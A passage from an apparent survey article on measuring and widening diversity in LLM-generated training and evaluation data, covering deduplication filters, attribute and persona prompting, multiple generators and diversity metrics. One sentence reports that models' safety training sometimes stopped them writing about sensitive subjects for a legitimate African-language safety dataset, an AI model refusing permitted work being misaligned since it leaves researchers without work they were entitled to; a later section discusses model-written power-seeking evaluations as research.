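A clean MinHash result is therefore weak evidence of diversity. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) reports that MinHash identified only 1,729 near-duplicates in a synthetic science corpus of 159.6 million documents, and presents this as confirmation that the content is highly diverse. The result shows only that the generator rarely reused long stretches of wording. MinHash would also have missed most paraphrases in Lazem and Teahan's sample, where 57.8% of strings were unique by exact matching and 56.3% by MinHash. The small difference between those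 figures is therefore weak evidence for their conclusion that the repetition was mostly verbatim rather than paraphrased.

MinHash can also remove too much. *Fine-T2I* (2026), a dataset for training image generators, compared embeddings instead because its generated prompts often had the same sentence pattern but differed in an important detail.

### Filters that compare meaning

An embedding filter stores an embedding of every accepted example and rejects a new example if its cosine similarity to any stored one is above a cut-off. Lingo and Chhajer say that "smart water bottle" and "intelligent hydration vessel" have nearly identical embeddings, although they share no words. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) compared several similarity scores on test problems that a language model had reworded. In most cases, cosine similarity identified the reworded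 pairs better than ROUGE-L or other measures of shared wording.

In *Physics-R1*, Yang (2026) looked for training problems that repeated test problems, which requires the same kind of comparison as finding near-duplicates within a training set. Word overlap missed one reworded problem (Jaccard score 0.31, cut-off 0.4), but embeddings caught it (cosine similarity 0.91, cut-off 0.85). In a sample of 1,679 training records, word overlap alone matched 3.3% to a test problem, all of them exact copies. Adding embeddings raised the figure to 8.8%.

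An embedding filter could also catch the two library questions, depending on the embedding model and the cut-off. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, scored the same 1,379 sentence pairs with six common embedding models. One model scored 17.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or higher, while another scored 84.5% that high. People gave 24.5% of the pairs a similarity rating of at least 0.8. The models ranked the pairs in largely the same order, but each compressed its scores into a different range.

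Developers nevertheless tend to take a round-number similarity cut-off from earlier work. The cut-off for removing repeated training examples is 0.70 in *DecomposeRL* (2026), 0.85 in Lingo and Chhajer's system and 0.90 in *Increasing LLM Coding Capabilities through Diverse Synthetic Coding Tasks* (2025). Nobody can tell which of these is strictest without knowing the embedding model used for each. Tacheny addresses this by fitting a curve that converts each model's scores into human ratings. At a cut-off of 0.8 on raw scores, between 29% and 73% of the accepted pairs were truly similar, depending on the model. After the conversion, the range was 79% to 86%.

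Even with one model, no single similarity cut-off separates duplicates from the rest. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) used 0.8, and its appendix lists the generated ideas "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting" and "Quantum Superposition Prompting". They scored 0.77, so the filter treated them as different. Yang found the opposite error when comparing one training set with six test sets. Of the 4,846 pairs that scored at least 0.85, a language model judged only 134 to be real duplicates. It judged every pair above 0.95 to be a duplicate, but only 1.5% of those just above 0.85. Most of the non-duplicates were different problems on the same topic.

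Having a language model compare the flagged pairs is now a common last step. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) found this more accurate than word overlap or embeddings alone. In the coding dataset, a 27-billion-parameter model checks whether two flagged tasks are functionally the same, because two sorting problems can look alike but have different constraints. Checking only the flagged pairs keeps the compute manageable. But duplicates that score below the cut-off never reach the model, so the cut-off should be low enough that some flagged pairs turn out not to be duplicates.

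Paraphrases may also do more harm as trained models improve. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, compared the weight updates that a model would make after reading a document and an altered copy, such as a translation. In weak models, the updates mainly reflected surface features such as the language. In stronger models, they pointed in increasingly similar directions, so the copy taught the model less that was new. The team describes the loss with an effective number of examples:

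$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+\rho\,(n-1)/K}$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $K$ is the number of distinct meanings among them, and $\rho$ is the similarity between the updates from two examples with the same meaning. For example, 10,000 examples covering 1,000 meanings are equivalent to about 5,000 independent examples if $\rho$ is 0.1, but only about 1,700 if it is 0.5.

Kazdan and colleagues also measured how similar each document was to its nearest neighbour in corpora of different sizes. Beyond a certain size, close neighbours became much more common than the trend in smaller samples predicted. In a fully synthetic corpus, that size was about a tenth of what it was in web text. This is only one synthetic corpus, but the result suggests that a corpus of a hundred million documents could contain a lot of repetition even if MinHash finds few near-duplicates.

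### Steering the generator away from old ideas

Filtering wastes whatever the developer paid for the rejected examples. Lingo and Chhajer's system, Dynamic Context Evolution, tries to stop the generator from writing them. It still works in batches of five, but each batch goes through a loop:

1. The generator estimates how likely another model would be to come up with each idea, an adaptation of verbalized sampling. The system discards ideas rated 0.10 or higher. It would reject a smart water bottle rated 0.45 but keep a shipping container made of compressed farm waste rated 0.03.
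2. It embeds the remaining ideas, rejects any with a similarity above 0.85 to a stored idea, and stores the rest.
3. It rebuilds the prompt for the next batch. The new prompt lists the ten latest ideas, five from the most crowded regions of the embedding space, and the number of ideas in each category. It also includes one of four instructions in rotation: fill the emptiest categories, reverse an assumption behind recent ideas, borrow from another industry, or obey an extreme constraint such as using no electricity.

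The first 40% of batches explore broadly, and the rest mainly fill gaps. A run of 1,000 candidates costs about 50 to 60 cents, nearly all of it for generation. But each prompt depends on the previous batches, so a developer can't send all 200 requests at once.

Lingo and Chhajer tested the parts separately on ideas for packaging. The last column gives the number of clusters (groups of at least five similar ideas), a rough measure of breadth.

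| Set-up | Collapse rate | Clusters after 200 batches |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 5.6% | 11.0 |
| Obviousness filter | 3.2% | 14 |
| Similarity filter | 0% | 9 |
| Rebuilt prompt | 2.8% | 17 |
| Obviousness and similarity filters | 0% | 2 |
| Rebuilt prompt and similarity filter | 0% | 19 |
| All three | 0% | 17.7 |

Lingo and Chhajer ran plain prompting and the full system three times each, but most of their other figures come from a single run. The cluster counts are unstable. Plain prompting gave 2, 14 and 17 clusters in its three runs, and when they counted groups of three or more ideas as clusters, plain prompting had more than the full system (32.7 against 19.7). Still, all three set-ups with a rebuilt prompt did well on breadth, while the similarity filter alone reached nine clusters.

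The obviousness filter seems to add little. In the main packaging run, the full system accepted 950 of 1,000 ideas, and the similarity filter accounts for all 50 rejections. The generator was instructed in its prompt to aim for ideas rated below 0.10, and it apparently rated every idea that low. With plain prompting, it rated 85% of its ideas at 0.10 or higher. It is unclear from the ratings whether the instruction made the ideas much more unusual or mostly changed the numbers. The ratings correlated only very weakly (−0.065) with how typical an idea was by its embedding.

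### How much the 0% means

The full system's main result, a collapse rate of 0% in all three subjects, largely follows from how the filter and the metric are defined. The similarity filter rejects any idea that scores above 0.85 against a stored one. The collapse rate is based on how many late ideas score above 0.85 against early ones, using the same embedding model. Every set-up with the filter has a collapse rate of zero, including the one that ended with two clusters.

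Lingo and Chhajer checked the packaging result with a second embedding model, and the rate stayed at 0% at cut-offs of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90. This is reassuring, but the rate for plain prompting was also low with the second model. At the 0.85 cut-off it was only 0.8% (two of 250 ideas), compared with 4% with the first model in the same run, so the system had hardly any repetition to prevent. They report no such check for the exam questions, where repetition was worst.

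The share of ideas the similarity filter rejects is better evidence, because it measures how often the generator still produces near-duplicates. For exam questions, rebuilding the prompt cut rejections from 15.5% to 8.1%. For packaging ideas, it cut them from 30.1% to 11.0% with Claude Haiku 4.5, but only from 5.7% to 5.0% with GPT-5-mini. These are single runs, but the two larger drops suggest that rebuilding the prompt helps when the generator produces many near-duplicates.

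Plain prompting also did surprisingly well on the study's other main measure, which multiplies the generator's rating of how unusual an idea is by the idea's distance from its nearest stored neighbour. The result is the last batch's average as a percentage of the first batch's. For packaging, the full system retained 23.6% and plain prompting 20.4%, averaged over three runs, a difference that could easily be chance. Under the second embedding model, plain prompting ranked first of seven set-ups, with 32.7% against 28.7% for the full system. Lingo and Chhajer point out that a method with a low initial score can retain a high percentage of it and still score low. The full system had a clearer lead in the other two subjects, such as 26.2% against 16.8% for exam questions, but those results come from one run each.

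The only models they trained on the output were small classifiers that predicted the generator's own category labels. They tested each classifier on a held-out fifth of the same synthetic dataset, not on real data. With the number of categories held fixed, classifiers trained on the full system's data scored slightly higher than those trained on data from plain prompting for packaging (19.3% against 17.1%) and writing (14.2% against 13.2%), but far lower for exam questions (12.7% against 83.8%).

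The exam result has two likely causes. The full system's categories had only 54 training examples left, compared with 355 for plain prompting. Repetition can also inflate the score for plain prompting, because the training set may contain near-duplicates of test questions. When Lingo and Chhajer loosened the similarity cut-off to 0.90, the number of training examples rose to 164 and the score to 44.9%.

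In a more informative test, Lazem and Teahan trained a clinical language model on their corpus with and without duplicates, using the same number of tokens. The model trained without duplicates did better on two outside benchmarks for recognising diseases. However, the duplicates they removed included many copies of the original patient notes, which their pipeline had pasted into its records, so the gain doesn't come only from removing the generator's own repetition.

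### What a filter cannot add

A similarity filter makes a dataset smaller without making it broader. If the generator never writes about the library's printers, removing repeated questions about loans won't add questions about printers. Rebuilding the prompt helps only partly, because the system takes its categories from ideas already generated and can't list a subject as a gap if it has never come up. The labels also become less useful as the run goes on. The packaging run ended with 707 labels for 950 ideas, which made almost every category look empty. A developer who knows that visitors ask about printers has to put printers into the prompt, for example through a list of attributes or personas.

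A filter also keeps a smaller share of new examples as the dataset grows. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, a language model wrote 4,000 short research ideas on each of several topics. Half of the requests included published papers to make the ideas more varied. Removing every idea with a similarity above 0.8 to an earlier one left only 200 of the 4,000, and the total had almost stopped rising. The true number of distinct ideas may be even lower, since the quantum pair scored below the cut-off and was not removed.

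That ceiling varies by task and model. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) had models generate ideas for products that students might buy for under $50. Coverage of the space of possible products kept growing as they went from 100 ideas to 1,000, and came close to that of human ideas. Some areas that people had explored remained hard for the models to reach, however many ideas they generated. Newer models produced more varied ideas than older ones, though still less varied than people's. However, 1,000 ideas is fewer than 4,000, and product ideas may be easier to vary than research ideas on a narrow topic.

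## Narrow topic coverage and how to widen it

A dataset without duplicates can still miss a whole subject. For example, the prompt "Write a question that a library visitor might ask" leaves the subject, the tone and the visitor's age open. The generator usually fills these in with the same few values, so the dataset may have no questions about the library's printers.

Let $c$ be what the prompt fixes, such as "a news article about the federal budget", and let $a$ be an attribute that it leaves open, such as the place. The probability of a text $x$ is then

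$$P(x \mid c) = \sum_a P(a \mid c)\, P(x \mid c, a)$$

Here $P(a \mid c)$ is the generator's own distribution over places. A script that picks the place and writes it into the prompt replaces this distribution with one the developer controls, but $P(x \mid c, a)$ still follows the generator's defaults. Methods for widening coverage differ mainly in which attributes the developer supplies and where their values come from.

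### AttrPrompt

Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*, measured these defaults. They had GPT-3.5 write training data for four topic classifiers, covering New York Times articles (26 topics), Amazon reviews (23), Reddit posts (45) and Stack Exchange questions (50). The plain prompt for news named only the topic:

> Suppose you are a news writer. Please generate a {topic-class} news in NYT.

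A location classifier placed 68.01% of the resulting articles in North America and 0.69% in Africa. These figures are approximate, because the classifier assigned a continent even when an article named no place, and it agreed with human annotators on only 82% of a sample of 100 articles. Real New York Times articles also lean heavily towards North America, but the generated articles did not always follow the newspaper's geographic distribution. Real articles about tennis were set in North America much more often than in Oceania, while generated ones were set in Oceania more often than in North America.

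The team's method, AttrPrompt, keeps the plain prompt and adds four requirements. For the topic "federal budget", one version requires the article to:

1. focus on defense spending
2. have between 30 and 80 words
3. read as investigative journalism
4. take place in North America

The next article gets a new random combination. Ten subtopics, two lengths, five styles and six continents give 600 combinations per topic. ChatGPT proposed the attributes and most of their values, and the team chose among its suggestions.

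Some subtopics fit more than one topic. ChatGPT suggested the effect of trade tariffs on manufacturers as a subtopic of "economy", but it fits "international business" equally well, so the label on an article about it would be arbitrary. To filter these out, the team had ChatGPT name the five most similar topics and check each subtopic against them, then dropped any subtopic related to one of the five. The filter raised accuracy by 0.9 points on news and 4.4 points on reviews.

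Yu and colleagues then trained BERT, a small language model, on each kind of data and tested it on real text. Each generated dataset had as many examples as the real training set.

| Dataset | Vocabulary: plain | Vocabulary: attributed | Vocabulary: real | Accuracy: plain | Accuracy: attributed | Accuracy: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 20,600 | 21,400 | 70,800 | 75.5% | 81.3% | 83.8% |
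| Amazon | 11,600 | 14,000 | 44,700 | 57.3% | 66.1% | 82.2% |
| Reddit | 19,900 | 25,400 | 50,800 | 53.5% | 63.3% | 84.2% |
| Stack Exchange | 13,300 | 17,800 | 52,300 | 42.9% | 49.0% | 67.6% |

Classifiers trained on data from attributed prompts scored 6 to 10 points higher than those trained on data from plain prompts. This nearly closed the gap to real data on news, but on the other three datasets they still scored 16 to 21 points below classifiers trained on real data. On news, accuracy rose by almost six points although the vocabulary barely grew, so vocabulary size is a poor guide to how much the classifier improved.

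Two further tests suggest that the variation itself helped. Raising the temperature of the plain news prompt from 1 to 1.5 or 2 added less than a point. Fixing one attribute while the others varied usually lowered accuracy, and always using the best value for each attribute did clearly worse than combining values at random.

AttrPrompt is best known for the claim that it matches the plain prompt at 5% of the query cost. This held on all four datasets, but the plain prompt is a weak baseline. On Stack Exchange, matching it means 43% accuracy, compared with 68% for real data. The benefit also varied on simpler tasks, with gains of 8.4 points on a news dataset with four topics but only 0.3 points on classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

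AttrPrompt made articles on the same topic less alike, but it also made news articles on different topics more alike, raising their average similarity from 0.10 to 0.16. A likely reason is that all 26 topics now shared the same continents, styles and lengths.

### Brainstorming tasks before writing examples

Unlike a classifier, a general-purpose retriever has to handle search tasks that nobody has listed in advance. To generate training data for their embedding model, Wang and colleagues first had GPT-4 brainstorm tasks. One request returned about 20 tasks, such as finding a company's financial reports from its stock ticker. They then used a separate request to generate an example for each task. In preliminary experiments, combining both steps in a single prompt produced less varied data.

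The split works for the same reason that asking for several jokes at once does. The script then puts the varied items from the list into separate requests. The 500,000 examples contained 150,000 distinct task instructions, or about three examples per instruction.

The second prompt also had placeholders that the script filled at random. They set the type, length and clarity of the query, the minimum length of the documents, and the language. Query length, for example, was under 5 words, 5 to 10 words, or at least 10. The script chose among 93 languages but favoured the common ones, so the 75 rarest had only about 1,000 examples each. Placeholders like these vary the form of an example, but within each task GPT-4 still chose the subject and invented the documents.

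A model trained only on this data averaged 63.1 on MTEB, a collection of 56 English test datasets for embedding models. Adding human-labelled data raised the average to 66.6. Most of the gain came from retrieval, where the score rose from 46.9 to 56.9, while the classification score barely changed.

*Understanding the Influence of Synthetic Data for Text Embedders* (2025) reproduces this pipeline with open Llama models. The generated data again raised the MTEB average, by about 1.5 to 2.4 points for two Mistral models with the larger Llama as generator. To find out where the gains came from, the researchers sorted the generated tasks into four types by query and document length and trained a model on each of the 16 possible combinations.

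The gains were narrow. Tasks with long queries and short documents, the format closest to classification, raised classification scores by 6.65 points. Tasks with short queries and long documents raised reranking scores by 0.27 points but lowered sentence similarity scores by 1.34. Tasks in which both were short brought no significant improvement in any category, and most individual test datasets showed no significant gain from any of the generated data. Generating data for a long list of tasks therefore does not guarantee that the trained model improves broadly.

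### Personas

A persona is a short description of an imagined user that the developer adds to the prompt so that the generator writes as that person. It can change both the vocabulary of a query and its purpose. For example, a tourist and a retired teacher might want different things from the same library page.

*Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used personas to generate queries for documents from the training corpus of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. For each document, a retriever found five suitable roles for the asker in a library, and the generator picked the best fit. The prompt also specified the query's type, difficulty, length and language. Whichever role is chosen, the document still limits what the query can be about.

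The pipeline produced about 150 million pairs, and the largest resulting model had the highest average in the team's comparison on multilingual MTEB in June 2025. That score measures the whole system, not how much the roles contributed. For the last stage of training, the team kept about 12 million pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.7. That cut-off favours queries that obviously match their document, so it may have removed some of the unusual queries the roles were meant to add.

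Direct tests of personas are less encouraging. *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) compared two sets of persona-based instructions with two sets written by people. One test measured how much a compression program could shrink the text, since repetitive text shrinks more. The persona-based sets shrank by factors of 2.84 and 3.20, and the human ones by 2.58 and 2.47. The persona-based sets were also more repetitive on the other four measures.

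They then had models answer 100 creative-writing prompts with and without personas. For Llama 3.3 70B, adding a persona lowered the compression factor only from 2.77 to 2.71, and a short persona such as "a PR manager" worked as well as one that detailed the manager's expertise. Capping answers at roughly the length of the human ones, with no persona, lowered it to 2.57, though length itself affects such scores. The larger DeepSeek-V3 benefited more from personas, but the extra detail again hardly mattered. These measures mostly capture wording, so personas might still widen the range of subjects.

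### Real documents as seeds

Real documents are a more dependable source of subjects. If the library's developer pastes each help page into a prompt in turn, the page about printing will produce questions about printing, even if the generator would rarely produce any without the page. The Promptagator recipe already does this. However, this method leaves the angle of each question to the generator, and it can't produce questions on subjects that visitors ask about but no page covers.

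Documents and personas can be combined. In *CustomIR*, Paull (2025) had GPT-4o write keyword, open-ended and task-oriented queries for 10,077 emails from the energy company Enron and 1,678 messages from a company's Slack workspace. Training a small retriever on these queries raised the share of relevant documents it found in its top ten results from 55.0% to 56.6% on the emails and from 71.0% to 73.1% on the messages. The test queries came from the same generator, so the gain may be smaller on real queries. Paull separately tested the filter for relevant documents wrongly labeled as irrelevant, but not the query styles, so the styles' share of the gain is unknown.

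Some developers start from existing training pairs instead of raw documents. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *QZhou-Embedding Technical Report*, used a language model to paraphrase and extend datasets that were too small. Paraphrasing adds new wording but no new topics.

### Several generators in place of one

Every method so far leaves $P(x \mid c, a)$, the generator's habits once the attributes are set, unchanged. A second generator has different habits. Suppose that two texts from the same model have an average similarity of $s_w$ and two texts from different models have an average of $s_b$. If $K$ models contribute equally, a random pair has an expected similarity of

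$$\frac{1}{K}\, s_w + \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right) s_b$$

With $s_w = 0.7$ and $s_b = 0.5$, one model gives 0.70, two give 0.60, five give 0.54 and fifteen give 0.51. Adding the second model achieves half of the possible improvement, and adding more can never bring the value below $s_b$. That limit matters because models from different companies share many of their most common answers, such as "oak" for a tree.

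Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, tested this on comments for nearly 7,500 YouTube videos, using 35 models from nine providers. Either one model or up to about 15 wrote the comments for each video. In half the set-ups, the prompt also named an aspect to comment on, such as a phone's technical specifications. They found these aspects, eight or nine per video, by clustering real comments.

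One model with aspects covered a wider range of subjects than several models without them, and adding more models to the aspects brought little further gain. Among the generated comments, those from several models without aspects varied most in tone, such as humour, sarcasm and emotion. Changing one model's sampling settings made no significant difference. Human comments were the most varied on every measure of spread.

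As the formula predicts, diversity rose sharply with the first few extra models and then levelled off. Models from the same provider were also more alike than models from different providers, so a developer who can use only two generators should probably choose them from two providers.

### Problems with the list

Supplying attributes shifts part of the coverage problem to the list of attributes, which a language model often writes. ChatGPT proposed AttrPrompt's subtopics, and GPT-4 proposed the search tasks. If the library's developer asks a generator for a list of subjects and the list omits printers, none of the later prompts will mention them. People can correct a list of twenty subjects much more easily than a dataset of 20,000 questions, but only if they know what is missing.

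There is some evidence that a list written by a model can be good enough. For newer videos, Tripto and colleagues had a language model propose the aspects from information about the video instead of taking them from real comments, and the gap between generated and human comments stayed about the same. However, it is probably easier to guess what people will discuss about a video than what they will search for.

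Random combinations can also be implausible. One AttrPrompt article reports from Tokyo on cuts in the "federal budget", although Japan has no federal government. Matching roles to documents, as in the Qwen3 pipeline, avoids some of these mismatches but requires an extra search for every document.

Naming an attribute in the prompt doesn't help if the generator knows little about it. *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety dataset for African languages, put a country and a category of harm in each prompt because existing datasets have few local scenarios. It chose Grok 3 after early trials in which several models had little current information about individual countries, and their safety training sometimes stopped them from writing about sensitive subjects.

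An even spread may not match real use either. AttrPrompt generates as many articles about Oceania as about North America, unlike the New York Times. Accuracy on real articles rose anyway, presumably because location is a weak clue to the topic. But if half of the visitors using a library search box ask about renewals and 1% ask about printers, giving both the same number of examples takes training data away from the most common question.

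Tripto and colleagues found that using several models without aspects gave the widest spread of tone among the generated comments, but adding aspects brought the proportions closer to those in human comments. A developer with search logs can sample subjects at their real frequencies and set a minimum for the rare ones. Without logs, an even spread across subjects is a guess, though probably a better one than the generator's defaults.

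### Safety tests written by models

AI safety researchers also generate questions to test models, and narrow coverage in those questions can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) included about 24,500 multiple-choice questions on 16 tendencies, such as seeking power. People wrote roughly a third of these questions and language models wrote the rest.

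*Improving model written evals for AI safety benchmarking*, a 2024 project from a research training programme, re-examined this dataset. Although both sets of questions were meant to measure power-seeking, Claude 3 Haiku chose the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written ones and 88% of the model-written ones. A simple classifier could tell the two sets' embeddings apart with 99% accuracy, and a language model's comparison of samples suggested that the sets differed in formality, real-world context and topics such as politics. Some questions appeared more than ten times.

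Formatting may explain part of the separation, because the model-written questions had inconsistent headings and the human-written ones did not. The human-written questions were also an imperfect standard, since a language model grading quality scored them 7.2 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.1 for the model-written ones.

The team used newer models to generate new questions in batches of 40, giving each batch one of 15 framings, such as a historical setting or a moral dilemma. When they also supplied topics extracted from the human-written questions, the difference in models' answers shrank to two or three percentage points. They left those topics out of the final version to avoid copying the human writers' gaps. Varied framings alone evidently did little to widen the question sets. Compared with the original model-written questions, one diversity score rose by 2.9% on average and another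 fell by 1%, with mixed results across the 16 categories.

A larger project a year later, *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), took its attributes from real use. The team was looking for situations that the written rules for AI models handle badly. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation". For each pair, a generator wrote a request in which the two values conflict, plus two versions in which the user already leans towards one of them. The team divided this work among Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 because they noticed that generators differed in style and in the topics they favoured.

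This produced more than 410,000 usable scenarios. From these, the team identified 300,000 in which even the most similar pairs led the tested models to behave differently. At least 150,000 of those differed in topic or in the user's opinion, so up to half may repeat both the topic and the opinion of another scenario. Some of this repetition is intentional, because the design called for three versions of each request.

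Newer pipelines plan more of the variety before generation. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) compares each draft with a store of approved scenarios. If the draft is too similar to an earlier one, the system flags it and suggests an unused field from a separate pool, such as financial trading or code review. Because the pool doesn't depend on what the generator has already written, the system can suggest a field that has never come up. *SIGMA* (2026) has the generator list pairs of good and bad behaviour without any context, then place them in a field, to avoid repeating the same dilemma in different settings.

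A single diversity score for the whole set can hide that kind of repetition. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026), a privacy test with 160 generated scenarios, reported an average cosine similarity of 0.42 and concluded that the scenarios had little redundancy. Scenarios from different sectors averaged 0.39, but those from the same sector averaged 0.66. Only about a tenth of all pairs come from the same sector, so the overall average mostly reflects the choice of sectors. The same-sector average is a more useful check on the generator, though including the sector's name in each text probably raised it somewhat.

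## How diversity is measured and what it does to the trained model

Two diversity scores can rank the same pair of datasets in opposite orders. Take two very small sets of questions for the library:

| Set A | Set B |
|---|---|
| How do I renew a book? | How do I renew a book? |
| Can I extend my loan? | How do I print a page? |
| Is it possible to keep this novel longer? | How do I replace a card? |

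Set A contains one question worded three ways, so its wording is more diverse than Set B's. Set B covers three subjects, which makes it more diverse by subject, but it uses the same sentence pattern for all of them. A developer who checks only wording or only subject can miss the fault that matters for the task.

### Scores based on wording

Distinct-n is the simplest score. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words, and distinct-n is the share of n-grams that are different from one another:

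$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

With $n = 2$, Set A has 16 word pairs, all different, and scores 1. Set B has 15 word pairs but only 11 different ones, because "how do" and "do I" each occur three times, so it scores 0.73. Gibberish would also score close to 1. The score tends to fall as a dataset grows, since common phrases recur, so it's only useful for comparing datasets of similar size.

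Self-BLEU is built on BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many of a text's n-grams also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU takes each of the $N$ texts in turn, uses all the others as references, and averages the results:

$$\text{Self-BLEU} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{BLEU}\left(x_i, \{x_j\}_{j \neq i}\right)$$

A high Self-BLEU score means a lot of repeated wording. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, compared human and language-model answers to the same instructions. They subtracted Self-BLEU from 1 and multiplied by 100, so higher scores mean more diversity. The human answers scored 89.2 and the models' answers 79.6. The models' answers were about three times as long, which may explain part of the gap. Like distinct-n, Self-BLEU does not detect when texts repeat the same idea in different words.

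### Scores based on meaning

The usual alternative is to embed every text and average the cosine distance over all pairs:

$$\bar{d} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - \cos(h_i, h_j)\right)$$

On this score, Schaffelder and Gatt's human answers got 0.971 and the models' answers 0.951, a much smaller gap than in wording. Such numbers need a baseline from the same kind of text, as the dispute over the "hivemind" result showed. Even with a baseline, the average can stay high when most of a dataset is duplicated. If a dataset contains ten copies of each of 500 unrelated texts, nine-tenths of it is redundant, but only 0.18% of its pairs are copies, so the mean distance is 0.998, close to the maximum.

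The Vendi score handles this case better. It starts from a table $K$ of the similarities between all $N$ texts, with 1 for each text's similarity to itself, and takes the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/N$. These eigenvalues add up to 1, so they can be treated as shares:

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

The result is the effective number of different texts, which ranges from 1 when all the texts are identical to $N$ when the $N$ texts have nothing in common. For two texts with a similarity of 0.7, the eigenvalues are 0.85 and 0.15, and the score is about 1.5. The dataset with ten copies of every text scores 500 out of a possible 5,000.

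The Vendi score's weak point is its dependence on the embedding model. If every pair among 500 questions has a similarity of 0.7, the score is about 12. If another embedding model gives the same pairs a similarity of 0.5, it's about 44. Tacheny's comparison of six embedding models found differences in range at least that large, so a Vendi score means little without the name of the embedding model. With plain cosine similarity, the score also can't exceed the number of dimensions in the embedding, however large the dataset.

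### The effective number of topics

The same formula works on topic labels, and here it is easy to follow by hand. If topic $k$ has share $p_k$ of the dataset, the effective number of topics is the exponential of the Shannon entropy:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\right)$$

The exponential of the entropy is 10 for a dataset with ten equally common topics. If one topic instead takes 82% of the dataset and the other nine take 2% each, the large topic contributes $0.82 \times 0.198 = 0.163$ to the entropy and the nine small ones contribute $9 \times 0.02 \times 3.912 = 0.704$. The total is 0.867, and $e^{0.867}$ is about 2.4. The dataset still contains all ten topics, but it is only as varied as one with 2.4 equally common topics.

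This number depends on how the labeller divides the topics. If the labeller grouped the nine small topics under "other", it would drop to 1.6. It also doesn't measure repetition within a topic. *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data* (Havrilla, Dai and colleagues, 2024) found that, in general, scores based on wording or embeddings work for any text but often miss what matters in a particular field, such as the technique a programming exercise calls for. Scores based on labels can capture that, but someone has to design the labels for each field.

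### Distance from real data

None of these scores involves real users. A distance from real data does, and the most common one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With $p_k$ as the real share of topic $k$ and $q_k$ as the generated share, it is

$$D = \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The divergence is 0 when each topic has the same share in the real and generated data. Suppose 82% of library visitors' questions are about renewals, while 82% of the generated questions are about membership cards. Within each set, every other topic has 2%. Both sets have an effective number of 2.4 topics, so they look equally diverse, but the divergence is almost 3. If the generated set leaves out a topic visitors ask about, such as printers, the divergence is infinite, so people usually give missing topics a small share before computing it. The main practical obstacle is that a developer needs a sample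 of real data, and many developers generate data because they have none.

Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, measured the distance between generated and human-written datasets by how a model learns each example. For every example, they recorded the average probability the model assigned to the right answer during training, how much this probability varied, and how often the model's top answer was right. They then compared the spread of these values in the two kinds of dataset. The prompt had no consistent effect on how close a generated dataset was to the human one. On film reviews with five levels of sentiment, examples from Llama 3.1 8B were very close to the human ones.

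Although the Llama reviews were about as hard to learn as the human reviews, they were worse training data. A classifier trained on the Llama reviews labeled 40.7% of real reviews correctly, compared with 58.1% for one trained on the human reviews. Classifiers trained on reviews from the other three generators scored between 38.3% and 43.0%. These results came after the team had removed near-duplicates and topped up the generated sets to the size of the human one, which often meant generating 3 to 25 times as much text as they kept.

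### Diversity and correctness

Some of a generator's outputs are unusual because few writers would think of them, and others because they are wrong. Less restrictive sampling produces more of both, as the film-review test in *ZeroGen* showed.

Suppose a cautious setting turns 1,000 requests into 400 distinct examples, of which 99% are correct. That leaves 396 correct examples and 4 incorrect ones. A looser setting gives 800 distinct examples, of which 80% are correct, or 640 correct and 160 incorrect. The second dataset has many more correct examples but also many more errors, so which one trains the better model depends on how much wrong labels harm training and whether a filter can find them.

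Havrilla and colleagues define diversity and quality in a way that creates the same tension. In abstract terms, they define diversity as an even spread over all possible examples, and quality as staying within the target task. Most possible strings are nonsense, so they suggest an even spread over natural sentences as a more sensible ideal. They concluded from the research available in late 2024 that quality mainly helps a model on test data that resembles its training data, and diversity mainly helps on data that differs from it.

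Filtering generated data for correctness can reduce its diversity. Promptagator keeps a query only if a retriever gives the top rank to the document the query was generated from. Tamber and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Dense Retrieval Models to Specialize with Listwise Distillation*, point out that this may discard good queries that are hard for the retriever. They kept a query if the retriever ranked its document in the top 20 and a much larger reranker then ranked it first. A more accurate filter lets developers keep more unusual examples without accepting more wrong ones.

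The trade-off is also milder when the variety comes from the prompt, because a list of subjects, as in AttrPrompt, changes what the generator writes about without making its word choices more random.

### More diverse, but further from real text

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, tried to vary diversity while holding everything else steady. For a task that involved answering questions about long stories, a language model wrote new questions for each story, and the team lowered diversity by replacing more of them with paraphrases of a single question. For a task that involved completing five-sentence stories, each request included a topic, such as "betrayal", from a list whose length the team varied.

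The researchers built seven versions of each dataset, each with about 30,000 examples, and ranked them by distinct-5. They fine-tuned models with 124 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on every version, then measured each model's loss on real test examples. A lower loss means that the model assigned higher probability to the real answers.

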